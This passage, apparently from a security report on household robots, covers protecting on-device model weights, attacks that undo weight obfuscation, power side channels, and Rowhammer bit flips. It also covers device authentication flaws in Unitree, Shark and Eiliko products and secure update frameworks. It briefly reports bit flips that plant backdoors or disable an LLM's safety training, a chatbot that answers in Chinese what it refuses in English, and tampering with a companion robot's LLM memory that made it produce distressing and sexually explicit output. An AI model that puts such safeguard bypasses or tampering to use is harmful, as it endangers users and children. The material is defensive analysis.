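Mao and colleagues assume that the TEE is secure, leave power analysis and similar attacks to other defences, and don't try to stop attackers from copying the model through queries. They also offer a proof that an observer learns nothing about the weights or the numbers entering a non-linear layer. The claim about those numbers looks too strong. Multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so an observer can count how many of the numbers entering a ReLU were negative. That doesn't by itself reveal the weights, but it is a reason for other researchers to attack the scheme.

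*MirageNet* presents ConvShatter, a scheme for convolutional layers, which image models use to slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture. ConvShatter splits each kernel into a part shared by the whole layer and a remainder, adds decoy kernels and shuffles the order. The accelerator processes all the pieces, and the TEE combines the right ones using instructions it stores. Zheng and colleagues report that ConvShatter runs at about 71% of the speed of a plain pipeline of TEE and graphics chip, compared with 56% for GroupCover, an earlier scheme.

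Copies of the protected models trained from ConvShatter's disguised weights were on average 0.56 times as accurate as copies made only by querying. A thief would therefore do better to ignore the weights and send queries, so the scheme protects a model no better than hiding it completely would. ConvShatter doesn't yet cover the attention layers of language models, and it assumes a perfect trusted execution environment (TEE). The paper is still a draft, with an unfilled placeholder in its abstract, so its figures need confirmation.

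### How attackers undo a disguise

Disguising a model's weights with fast, simple operations has a poor security record. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are combinations of four operations: shuffling a matrix's columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a simple pattern. The designers chose these operations because a trusted execution environment (TEE) can undo them quickly, but they leave each column's direction largely visible. For example, scaling the column (3, 4) by two gives (6, 8), which points the same way.

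This matters because companies often build a private model by retraining a public one, and the weight columns of the two models still point in similar directions. Zhou and colleagues' attack compares several disguised versions of the same weights to remove the added pattern, matches the columns to those of the public model, and then retrains briefly on less than 1% of the original amount of data. They tested it on five of the schemes and on a combination of all four operations, using models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for an attacker with the unprotected weights and 62.5% for one with only the public model and the same data.

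Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. Their attack gained nothing from it on average, though they didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise. Amulet also mixes both, so it should resist this attack for the same reason, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

Saini and colleagues found a different weakness in schemes that add random noise to the data before sending it to the accelerator. The TEE later has to subtract the noise's effect, and calculating that effect each time takes as much work as the original multiplication. Designers therefore store a few noise vectors, perhaps ten, along with their effects, and combine them in random proportions. With ten vectors, all the combinations lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions, even though they look random. An attacker who records enough of them can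 identify the subspace and filter out the noise. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes.

The same shortcut undermines some checks against tampering in which the TEE mixes test questions with known answers into the accelerator's work. An attacker who can recognise the test questions can answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Amulet avoids the problem by using new masks for every run. ConvShatter also computes the effects of its noise in advance, which is safe only if it never reuses them.

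### Queries, power traces and flipped bits

An attacker can train a copy of a model on its outputs, even if the model itself is perfectly hidden. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that detailed outputs, such as the model's confidence in each possible answer, make copying easier. A device that returns only its final answer forces the attacker to send more queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe how cloud providers watch for suspicious patterns of queries or slightly distort the answers, which makes the service somewhat worse for honest users. A robot maker has less control than a cloud provider once the robot is in someone's garage. The owner can show it as many scenes as they like and film what it does, and distorting its movements to hinder copying could be dangerous.

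Attackers can also recover a model's weights by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation while it runs the model on known inputs. They guess one weight at a time. For each guess, they predict how many bits will change inside the chip at a given moment, and so how much power it will draw. The guess whose prediction best matches the recordings, called traces, is probably right. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a single 32-bit weight from power measurements. *Kraken* (2026) targets the weights of a model on a graphics chip through the chip's radiation, measured both close up and from farther away.

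Recovering a whole model this way is much harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method. Making a copy of a neural network about as accurate as the original took 5,000 traces for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11, while 200,000 weren't enough for one with 21. Recovering the exact weights took more than 150,000 traces even for simple models.

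Rounding is one reason. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the numbers just above 8 are 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and the attacker can't tell the two apart. The data also varies less from one input to the next in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. At ten runs a second, recording ten million takes nearly 12 days. A patient owner could manage that, but the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Accelerators that do many multiplications at once make the task harder, according to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026). Such measurements may threaten the user's privacy sooner than the maker's weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes attacks that target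 the user's prompts and the model's replies.

An attacker can tamper with a model without having a copy of its weights. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring row flip. Many devices store each weight as an 8-bit whole number whose top bit counts for −128, so flipping that one bit turns a 5 into −123. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists an earlier attack that planted a backdoor with a single flip and another that disabled a language model's safety training.

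*ROBBIN* (2026) describes a backdoor inserted by flipping bits in memory while the model is running. A signature check at start-up won't detect it, because the stored file is still genuine. But the bits that flip easily differ between memory chips, so an attacker can't prepare one backdoor for a whole fleet. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses flipped bits on an Nvidia graphics chip to tamper with models and gain control of the host computer, though it demonstrates the full attack on only one chip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who don't know the weights, so keeping the weights secret isn't a sufficient defence. A robot can recheck the weights in memory at intervals, and reloading them from the signed file removes the change.

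### One exposed device and the rest of the fleet

An attacker who copies the weights from one robot can use them to attack robots they have never touched. The weights make it easy to calculate adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the model give a wrong answer. If every robot runs the same model, an input that fools one will fool them all. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a common defence, training a model on such inputs, stopped none of the attacks when the attacker had the same model.

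VeilNN is a proposed method for giving each device a different version of the model. It adds redundant parts to the network, splits and merges layers, and slightly changes the weights. At the recommended settings, it reduced the models' performance by about 3.3% on average. Zhang and colleagues then calculated adversarial examples on one model and tried them on others.

| Model the attacker has | Model under attack | Attacks that succeed |
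|---|---|---|
| The maker's original | Devices' own versions | 80.03% |
| One device's version | Other devices' versions | 45.51% |
| One device's version | The maker's original | 41.61% |

Across five ways of calculating the examples, an average of 49.19% of the attacks failed. The paper sometimes mislabels this figure as a reduction in successful attacks. Diversity helps, but an attacker with one device can still fool others about half the time. It helps much less if the original model leaks, so the maker has to guard that model closely on its own computers.

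The tests covered only image classifiers, and nobody knows whether a robot's movement model would tolerate such changes as well. Giving each robot a different version also complicates attestation, because the fleet service needs the correct hash for every robot instead of one for each release.

### Whether to treat the weights as public

One view is that a maker should assume that anyone can read the weights on its devices. A thief needs to succeed only once, and no update can recall a stolen copy. Most of the defences above assume a perfect TEE, which is hard to achieve in a chip that an attacker can take apart. Relying on secrecy can also draw effort away from other problems. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with the theft of intellectual property, while only a quarter of the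 attack papers did. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

The opposing view is that even temporary protection can be worth paying for. If a rival takes two years to extract a model that the maker replaces every year, the rival gets an outdated product. The difference between 62.5% and 91% accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' tests shows how much a thief can gain by using the weights instead of starting from a public model. Even modest obstacles deter people who would copy an unprotected file but won't spend months in a laboratory.

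The second argument is about money, and it holds for a maker whose model is better than those competitors can download. It is much weaker for safety, because delaying an attack on people by a year still leaves them exposed for the rest of the robot's life. A maker should therefore design the robot to be safe even if its weights are public. The low-level controller should block dangerous movements whatever the model outputs, and the weights should contain no passwords or household data. Signing the weights and encrypting them in storage are cheap enough for almost any product, and encryption also makes the weights easier to erase when the robot is retired. Whether to pay for a TEE or for disguising the model as well depends on how much the model would be worth to a thief by the time they extracted it.

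## How devices prove who they are, and who may command them

An attacker can control a robot without copying its model or altering its software if the robot accepts the attacker's commands as genuine. The robot and the maker's cloud service therefore have to check who sent each message (authentication) and whether the sender has permission for the requested action (authorisation). A household robot gets what it needs for these checks in stages, starting with a key at the factory and ending with a set of permissions in the cloud.

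### A key and a certificate for each unit

In a sound design, the robot's chip generates a key pair during manufacture, keeps the secret key in its hardware and gives out only the public key. The maker issues a certificate, a signed file that contains the robot's serial number and public key. The factory has to account for every certificate, because an extra one could let a counterfeit robot join the fleet.

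Anyone can copy a certificate, so showing one doesn't prove a robot's identity. When the robot connects, it has to sign a fresh random number from the cloud service, as it does for attestation. The service verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. It should also check that the maker hasn't withdrawn the certificate, as the maker might after a theft or when the robot is retired.

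If the service doesn't check the signature, anyone who knows a robot's serial number can impersonate it, and makers often print serial numbers on the box. If all the robots share one key, a valid signature doesn't show which robot produced it.

Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid, protected its set-up messages with shared keys. A researcher published the keys in July 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The magazine knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid. In December 2025, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a similar mistake in the Go2, Unitree's four-legged robot. Its phone app contained an encryption key that was the same for every Go2 and every copy of the app. Anyone who extracted the key could imitate the app or read the Wi-Fi password that a nearby owner was sending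 to their robot.

### Pairing with a phone

A new robot has no Wi-Fi password and no registered owner, so set-up usually begins over Bluetooth. The robot has to check that the phone belongs to someone entitled to set it up. It can ask for evidence of physical possession, such as a code printed inside the battery cover or a press of a button. Being within Bluetooth range is poor evidence, because a neighbour may be in range too. The phone also has to check the robot's certificate before sending the Wi-Fi password, which could otherwise go to an impostor. The two devices then agree on a new key for that session, so that anyone who records the messages cannot reuse them later.

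The G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1, lacked the robot's side of this check. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published an attack that starts over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the robot accepted the first set-up messages from devices that had never paired with it. It replied with an encrypted package containing its key.

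Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the package, so the robot's security depended on the service doing so only for authorized users. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the service decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the account holder owned the robot. The key was specific to one robot, unlike the Go2's shared key, but this gave little protection because anyone with an account could request it.

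Using the key and some programming errors in the robot's Wi-Fi software, Laflamme took full control of the computer that moves the robot. An attacker could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. A hijacked G1 could also attack others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far an attack would spread through a warehouse.

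### Binding to an account

Binding creates a cloud record that links the robot's serial number to its owner's account. Before creating the record, the service should have the robot sign a random number, which proves that the real robot is taking part. The service should also require the evidence from pairing that the user has the robot, and refuse if the robot already has an owner who hasn't released it.

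Huang and colleagues found that Unitree's service accepted the first claim it received for a Go2 with no registered owner, without requiring the robot to prove that it held a secret of its own. A stranger with the serial number and a way to imitate the app could therefore claim a new robot before the buyer finished setting it up, or one that had just been reset. To remove an owner, the service relied on the app's login token and asked for no proof from the robot. An attacker who captured and reused a removal request could remove the owner, then claim the robot. The same weakness would affect resale, which depends on removing one owner and adding another.

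These binding problems account for two of the ten flaws in the study.

| Part of the Go2 | Flaws that Huang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Pairing and network | Shared encryption key; predictable opening message; exposed Wi-Fi password; app that accepts any server's certificate; same default login password on every robot |
| Core software, app and account | Chatbot that answers in Chinese what it refuses in English; app that forwards commands from other apps on the phone; weak check when adding an owner; weak check when removing one |
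| Hardware port | USB mode that lets anyone copy or replace the firmware |

Only the chatbot flaw concerns the behaviour of an AI model. Huang and colleagues argue that the Go2's weaknesses reflect problems shared by other makers. They examined only one product, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim, although the failures at other companies also suggest it.

### Permission to send and receive commands

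Once a robot has an owner, its messages usually pass through a broker, a cloud program that delivers each message to the right recipient. The broker has to check that the sender is genuine and that it is allowed to send messages to the robot it is addressing. In Shark's robot vacuums, the second check was far too loose.

A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate and key from a Shark vacuum he owned. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, these credentials let him read messages from other Shark vacuums and send commands to them. The vacuums ran text from one message field as a system command, so he could take full control of a second vacuum he had bought and view its camera feed. An attacker could also have obtained home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. A security tester quoted in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found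 in Shark robot vacuum*, called it "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

In 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud, and 673,816 of those devices sent replies suggesting they supported the command feature. He didn't break into them, and Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

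The same mistake can affect people's credentials. In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal extracted a token that was supposed to prove he owned one DJI Romo vacuum, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, Fortune reported.

Azdoufal later investigated Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could read 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children from what appeared to be the whole active fleet. He could also change a robot's stored memories and how its language model responded. With a reporter's agreement, he altered the reporter's Eiliko, which then said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident and, in a later test, gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked,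 and the robot advised the reporter not to get into a stranger's car.

Nothing here limited who could read and change each robot's records. A language model's stored memory affects what it does next, so changing that memory is a way to command the robot. Secure boot and signed weights wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker can do it without altering the robot's software or model.

Some machines accept commands without a login. Three Spanish researchers found that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, could steer it and trigger its emergency stop, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The article also covers a new public database of flaws, in which 167 of the 255 robot-specific records describe network attacks that require neither a login nor any action by the user.

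### Least privilege for each robot

Least privilege means giving each device and person only the permissions they need. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots, numbered 0001 to 10000, and sets these permissions for robot 0417.

| Who connects | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 0417 | Commands for 0417 | Status of 0417 |
| Owner's phone | Status of 0417 | Start, stop and dock commands for 0417 |
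| Support technician | Fault log of 0417, for one hour after the owner agrees | Nothing |
| Update service | Software version of every robot | Signed updates for every robot |

A thief who extracts the secret key from robot 0417 can connect to the broker as that robot. If the thief then tries to send a command to robot 0982, the broker looks up what 0417 may do and refuses. The broker must take the number 0417 from the certificate it has just verified, because the thief could write a different number in the message.

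The maker can write one rule for all 10,000 robots that allows each to read only the commands addressed to the number in its own certificate. But if an engineer puts a wildcard, a symbol that matches any number, in place of the robot's number, each robot can read every other robot's commands. A wildcard in the rule that controls what each robot can write would let someone who stole one robot's key command all 10,000.

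The robots work normally even if the broker lets one robot access another, so ordinary tests won't reveal the mistake. Testers have to connect as one robot, try to read from and write to another, and confirm that the broker refuses. The maker should also limit what a command can do. If Shark's vacuums had accepted only a short list of commands such as "start" and "dock", a stranger could have annoyed their owners but couldn't have used those commands to watch the cameras.

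These limits don't protect robot 0417 itself, because the thief already has its key. The update service can also still access the whole fleet.

### Repairs in the cloud and on the robot

| Product | Devices exposed | Repair | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | Robots with firmware up to 1.5.2; attack tested on two | Ownership check, July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0, 1 September 2026 | Cloud, then robot |
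| Shark vacuums | 1,517,605 seen in one region; 673,816 gave the telltale reply | Fixed on 20 July 2026 | Cloud |
| Energize Lab's Eiliko | About 68,000 | Company wouldn't answer questions | Access controls would be in the cloud |
| Unitree Go2 | Every robot that uses the shared key | Huang and colleagues recommend unique keys and two-way authentication | Robot, app and cloud |

A check in the cloud runs on the maker's servers every time a request arrives. When the maker corrects the check, the new version applies at once to every robot, including those whose owners never install updates, so Shark's owners didn't have to do anything. A fix to software on the robot takes effect only after that robot has installed it.

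The G1 needed both an ownership check on Unitree's server and fixes for programming errors in the robot's own software. The new check stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, but The Hacker News notes that someone who already had a robot's key could still use it. The 1 September firmware reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme hasn't checked this.

Updates can also leave flaws unfixed in some robot models. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two other flaws in the Go2, which Laflamme and a colleague reported in autumn 2025. Unitree released an update on 24 February 2026, nearly four months after the first report. The company will probably leave one of the flaws unfixed in the Go2's EDU version because of what that version's users require.

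Replacing the Go2's shared key would be harder than correcting an ordinary programming error. An update could make each robot generate its own key pair, but the cloud service would have to match each new public key to a serial number. A robot that has never had its own secret can't prove its serial number, and an attacker might register a false key first. Giving each robot an identity in the factory is much easier because the maker knows which robot is receiving it.

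One cloud rule applies to every robot that depends on it, which makes repairs quick but flaws dangerous. An attacker can exploit a cloud flaw from anywhere, while a Bluetooth attack requires getting near the robot or near another robot that can pass the attack on. In a talk listed by the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Dividing a fleet limits the damage. Each of Shark's certificates worked only in its own Amazon region, so someone who stole one would have needed another to reach vacuums elsewhere.

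A repair can take months even when it needs no update. Tokay0 reported the Shark flaw on 1 March 2026, and the company fixed it 141 days later, shortly after he made the flaw public. Meanwhile, owners couldn't correct the rule themselves. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) advised them to disable remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi.

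Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in robot vacuums that work entirely offline. These avoid cloud flaws that expose every device at once, but the maker can't fix them remotely, and a local connection can be just as insecure, as the Vision 60 robot shows.

A compromise is to let the cloud service carry commands without being able to create them. During pairing, the robot stores the public key of the owner's phone. The phone then signs each command along with a number that increases every time, and the robot rejects any command with an invalid signature or an old number. Someone who took over the cloud service could delay or block commands but couldn't forge them. The owner would need a safe way to replace a lost phone, and a remote helper would need separate permission. Anyone who could get the robot to accept their update could still replace the program that checks the signatures.

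## Delivering updates without opening a new way in

Updates can repair most of the flaws described so far, but attackers can use the update channel to take over a whole fleet. Similar attacks have hit ordinary computers. *Deep Dive TUF* (Cappos and Kuppusamy, 2018) lists the Flame malware, which abused Windows Update in 2012, and the NotPetya attack, which infected multinational companies in 2017.

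### From the maker's build to a working robot

Suppose the household robot runs version 8.1 and the maker wants to replace it with 8.2. Engineers build the new software from its source code, test it, and sign it together with a description of its size, hash and compatible models. They publish it on a download server. The robot finds the new version at its next check, downloads it, and verifies the signature, hash and model number.

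The robot's storage has two partitions, A and B, each large enough for the complete system. The robot is running from A, so it writes version 8.2 to B. If the power fails during the write, A is undamaged and the robot starts as before. Once B is complete, the robot does a trial restart from B, and secure boot checks the new version as usual.

The new version then has to confirm that it works, for example by checking that the cameras deliver pictures and the motor controllers respond. If it doesn't confirm this after a few attempts, the bootloader goes back to A. This test can catch software that doesn't start properly, but it can't show whether a new model behaves well.

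A robot with 8 gigabytes of weights needs room for 8 more if it keeps a spare partition. To save space, some devices keep only a small recovery program that can download a fresh copy. Moran (2021) notes in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* that a bootloader that finds invalid software must either select a valid version or obtain one. Makers generally avoid updating the bootloader itself, because a failed update could leave the device with no way to recover.

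### Why one signature isn't enough

The Update Framework's *Security* page lists several attacks that need only correctly signed files. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, an attacker who controls the robot's network connection keeps sending the same outdated list of versions, so the robot gets no notice of a fix. A mix-and-match attack combines files the maker never released together, such as a new main program and an old arm-control program.

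Relying on one key also makes its theft disastrous. Makers who release frequent updates are tempted to keep the key on the server, where a single break-in exposes it. The maker then has no safe way to tell the robots to stop trusting that key, because the thief can sign messages with it too.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF), whose development began in 2009, is a general design for update systems. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

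| Role | What it signs | Where its keys usually are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of genuine files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current Targets lists | Online or offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest Snapshot list | Online |

The robot fetches the small Timestamp list first. If the hash in it hasn't changed, there is nothing new to download. Otherwise the robot fetches the new Snapshot list, then the Targets list, then the software. It rejects any list that has expired, lacks the required signatures or is older than the last one it accepted.

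The expiry dates limit freeze attacks. If the Timestamp list expires after a day and an attacker keeps sending yesterday's, the robot can tell that something is wrong. It can't force the update through, but it can keep working and report the problem. The robot needs a trustworthy clock, because an attacker who controls the clock can make expired lists look current by setting it back, or make every list look expired by setting it far forward. Uptane, an adaptation of TUF for vehicles, advises against taking the time from civilian GPS because attackers often fake its signals.

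Important roles need signatures from several keys. In Uptane's example, eight administrators each hold a Root key, and a new Root list needs five signatures. A thief would need five keys to sign a list, while the maker could lose three and still sign one. The Targets list needs signatures from three of four keys. Root lists can stay valid for a year because the keys rarely change.

To replace a Root key, the maker publishes a new Root list signed by enough keys from the old list and enough from the new one. A robot that has been in storage for two years fetches every Root list it missed, in order, so it can trace the changes from a key it already trusts to the current ones.

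### Uptane and the theft of each key

TUF identifies genuine files, but a machine with many controllers also needs a way to identify which files are meant for it. Uptane therefore uses two repositories, each with its own set of the four roles. The Image repository covers all genuine software, and people sign its lists, mostly with offline keys. The automated Director repository receives a signed report of what a vehicle has installed, looks up the vehicle's parts, and signs a list of what each controller should install next.

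Under Uptane's full verification, the vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if its name, size and hash match in both repositories. A slow controller may do only partial verification, which checks the Director's Targets list. The standard was written for ground vehicles but also suggests medical devices and drones as possible uses, and the same structure suits a household robot.

With Uptane's recommended keys, the effects of a theft vary widely.

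| What the thief has | What the thief can do | How the maker recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One controller's own key | Send false reports about that controller | Replace the key in person |
| The time server's key | Hide updates with an old time, or block them with a future one | Name a new time key in the Root list |
| The Director's online keys | Withhold updates or combine genuine files that don't work together | Replace the keys through Root, then inspect and update machines in person |
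| A supplier's keys | Sign malicious software for that supplier's parts, but not install it without control of both repositories | Replace the supplier's keys and update affected machines in person |
| The Director's online keys and enough Image keys to publish files | Install anything on any machine | Replace the keys, restore the repository from an offline backup and update every machine in person |
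| Four of eight Root keys | Nothing | Replace the stolen keys |
| Five of eight Root keys | Choose new keys for every role in that repository | Deliver a new Root list outside the update system |

Partial verification, in which a controller checks only the Director's list, weakens this protection. An attacker who has stolen the Director's Targets key and can send messages on the vehicle's internal network can install malicious software on such a controller. These controllers also can't securely replace their trusted keys over the air.

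Uptane recommends repairs in person because a maker can't be sure a compromised controller will install what it receives. A carmaker can ask owners to visit a dealer. A company that ships robots to people's homes may have to collect them or send technicians, which would be slow and expensive for a large fleet. TUF describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" after the theft of enough Root keys, since the attacker may already have installed malware on the affected machines.

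None of these keys helps if the maker signs malicious software by mistake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Longer Chip Lifecycles Increase Security Threat* describes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers put malicious code into updates that the company then authenticated as its own. Uptane does not cover this problem and suggests combining Uptane with in-toto, which keeps a signed record of each step between the source code and the finished file. The maker can then detect a changed file or an unauthorised step before release, but a trusted employee could still write malicious code.

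### SUIT and flaws in the updater

Small devices may not have enough memory to follow so many lists. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has designed a more compact format for these devices called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Its core is a manifest, a signed file that describes an update. From the manifest, a device can determine whether the software is compatible with its hardware, whether it is newer than the current version, and where to get and store it. The manifest also contains the installation commands, which come from a small set that includes copying data and comparing a hash.

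Moran's architecture separates the programmer who writes the firmware from the operator who deploys it. The programmer can't upload software to the server and start an update directly, so stealing one programmer's account isn't enough to send an update to the fleet.

*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), still a draft in June 2026, sets out the manifest's details. A device must verify the signature before it interprets any part of the manifest, so that an outsider can't exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The device must reject any manifest with a lower sequence number than its current one. After a power failure, it must be able to resume or restart the installation. A manifest can also carry several signatures made with different algorithms, which helps when a fleet has to switch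 algorithms.

The program that handles updates can still contain ordinary mistakes. OffSeq's vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-107133* (2026) describes one in the SEC100, a device from the sensor maker SICK. Its update handler put the name of an uploaded firmware file into a system command, so someone with service-level access could run their own commands and gain lasting control of the device.

SICK rated the severity at 7.2 out of 10, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used the flaw. OffSeq's entry lists the SEC100 before version 2.3.0 and the related SEC200 before version 1.2.0 as affected. As with Jetson's settings file, the signature may not cover the file name. An updater can avoid the problem by choosing its own file names and never passing outside text to a command.

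### Rollback protection with 32 fuses

To reject old software, a robot has to record how new its current software is. Uptane gives each piece of software a release counter, and the robot rejects any file with a lower count than the software it already has. The counter appears in both repositories' lists, so a thief who controls only the Director can't choose an old version. This check is easy to get wrong. releasealert.dev describes a flaw in which go-tuf, a TUF program library, compared new lists with a default version number of zero instead of the last number it had accepted, so every list passed.

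Someone with physical access could also defeat a counter in ordinary storage by copying the whole storage today and writing it back next year, which would restore the old software and the old counter together. Many chips therefore keep the counter in fuses.

Fuses can't count as high as ordinary memory with the same number of bits. Ordinary memory with 32 bits can count past four billion, but counting in binary sometimes requires clearing a bit, as when 01 changes to 10, and a fuse can't be cleared. Designers therefore usually burn one fuse for each step, so 32 fuses allow 32 steps. Semiconductor Engineering puts the expected working life of systems such as cars and robots at 15 years or more. Over 15 years, 32 fuses allow about 2.1 steps a year. A maker who burned one for every monthly release would run out after two years and eight months. The robot could still install updates after that,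 but it couldn't block any additional old versions.

Makers can save fuses by giving each release a security version number, separate from its ordinary release number. They raise the security version only when a release fixes a flaw serious enough that no robot should run the earlier software again. Because they can raise it only about twice a year, they may have to cover several fixes with one increase, which leaves the older releases installable in the meantime.

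Rollback protection also conflicts with the spare partition, which lets the robot return to an older version. Suppose 8.1 has security version 6 and 8.2 has security version 7.

| Stage | Partition A | Partition B | Fuses burned | Can the robot return to 8.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8.1 | Spare | 6 | Already running it |
| Trial of 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 6 | Yes |
| After 8.2 confirms its health | 8.1 | 8.2 | 7 | No |

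If the robot burned the seventh fuse before the trial and 8.2 didn't work, neither version would start. The robot should therefore wait to burn the fuse until 8.2 has confirmed that it is working properly. But until then an attacker can still install 8.1, and someone holding the robot could keep interrupting the trial so that it never finishes. The maker can at least see from the robot's version reports that it is stuck.

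Some faults appear only weeks later, after the fuse that blocks older versions has blown. The maker then can't return devices to version 8.1 and has to build an 8.3 that combines the old features with the security fix. A maker can prepare such a version in advance, but then has to test two releases instead of one.

Never raising the release counter would make it easy to return to any version, but Uptane advises against it because an attacker who controlled the Director could then install obsolete software. Moran and colleagues leave the choice to each application. They note that a trusted execution environment may need to stop working rather than run an older version. That rule is reasonable for a program that guards keys but dangerous for one that controls brakes.

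### Sending an update to 1% first

Makers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it first to a canary group, a few devices that they monitor before updating the rest. If a maker with 20,000 robots starts with 1%, a bad update caught at that stage can affect at most 200 of them.

But the other 19,800 robots keep the flaw the update was supposed to fix. A week's wait leaves them exposed for a total of 138,600 robot-days. The danger may increase during that week, because attackers who obtain the new version can compare it with the old one to find what the maker fixed.

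A small group can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one robot in 100, the chance that it appears at least once among 200 randomly chosen robots is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 87%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%, and a missed fault would break about 20 robots in a full release. Expanding to 2,000 robots before the full release raises the chance of catching the rarer fault to 86%. These figures assume that the canary group resembles the fleet. Robots in employees' homes, with new hardware and good Wi-Fi, may all work while older ones fail.

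How long an update should stay in the canary group depends on what it does. A new feature can stay there for weeks. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw an update fixes, the maker may be able to justify only a few hours, with the spare partition as protection if the fix is bad.

### Updating a machine that moves

A robot can keep working while it downloads an update and writes it to the spare partition, provided that this doesn't slow its controller. The restart should wait until the robot is docked, its hands are empty and its brakes hold without power, because a robot that restarts on a staircase may fall. Uptane gives a parked vehicle as an example of a safe condition. The IETF's *SUIT Update Management Extensions* (2022) lets a manifest set a minimum battery level and require the device's application to give permission before the update starts. The application is a good place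 for this check because it tracks what the machine is doing.

Updating several controllers together is harder. Installing only half of the update could be worse than installing none if, for example, the new main program sends speeds in a format that the old arm controller misreads. One remedy is a two-phase commit. Each controller stores its new software and reports that it is ready. Once all of them have reported, a coordinator tells them to switch. If any controller fails, all of them return to the old version.

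This requires enough storage for both versions on every controller and a coordinator that doesn't fail permanently or come under an attacker's control. Uptane doesn't guarantee that a set of updates will install completely, but it advises the Director not to send a new set that could conflict with software still on the vehicle. If the report on the last set never arrived, the Director may have to wait before sending another.

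Poor connections often delay updates. A delta update is a smaller download because it contains only the differences from the installed version, but the maker has to know exactly which version the robot has. An attacker can slow a download almost to a standstill without breaking the connection, so Uptane requires controllers to monitor the speed. For machines that are rarely online, a technician can bring the update on a USB stick, and the robot should check it as strictly as a download.

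### The Jeep update of October 2025

A faulty update to one component can disable another. Cars.com's *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* reports that Jeep sent out an infotainment update on Friday, 10 October 2025. Over the weekend, owners of Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids reported suddenly losing power while driving, and some needed a tow.

The manufacturer's report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), traces the problem to new software in the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks. The software could communicate incompletely with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and the processor could then reset. If that happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and the manufacturer believed all of them had the defect.

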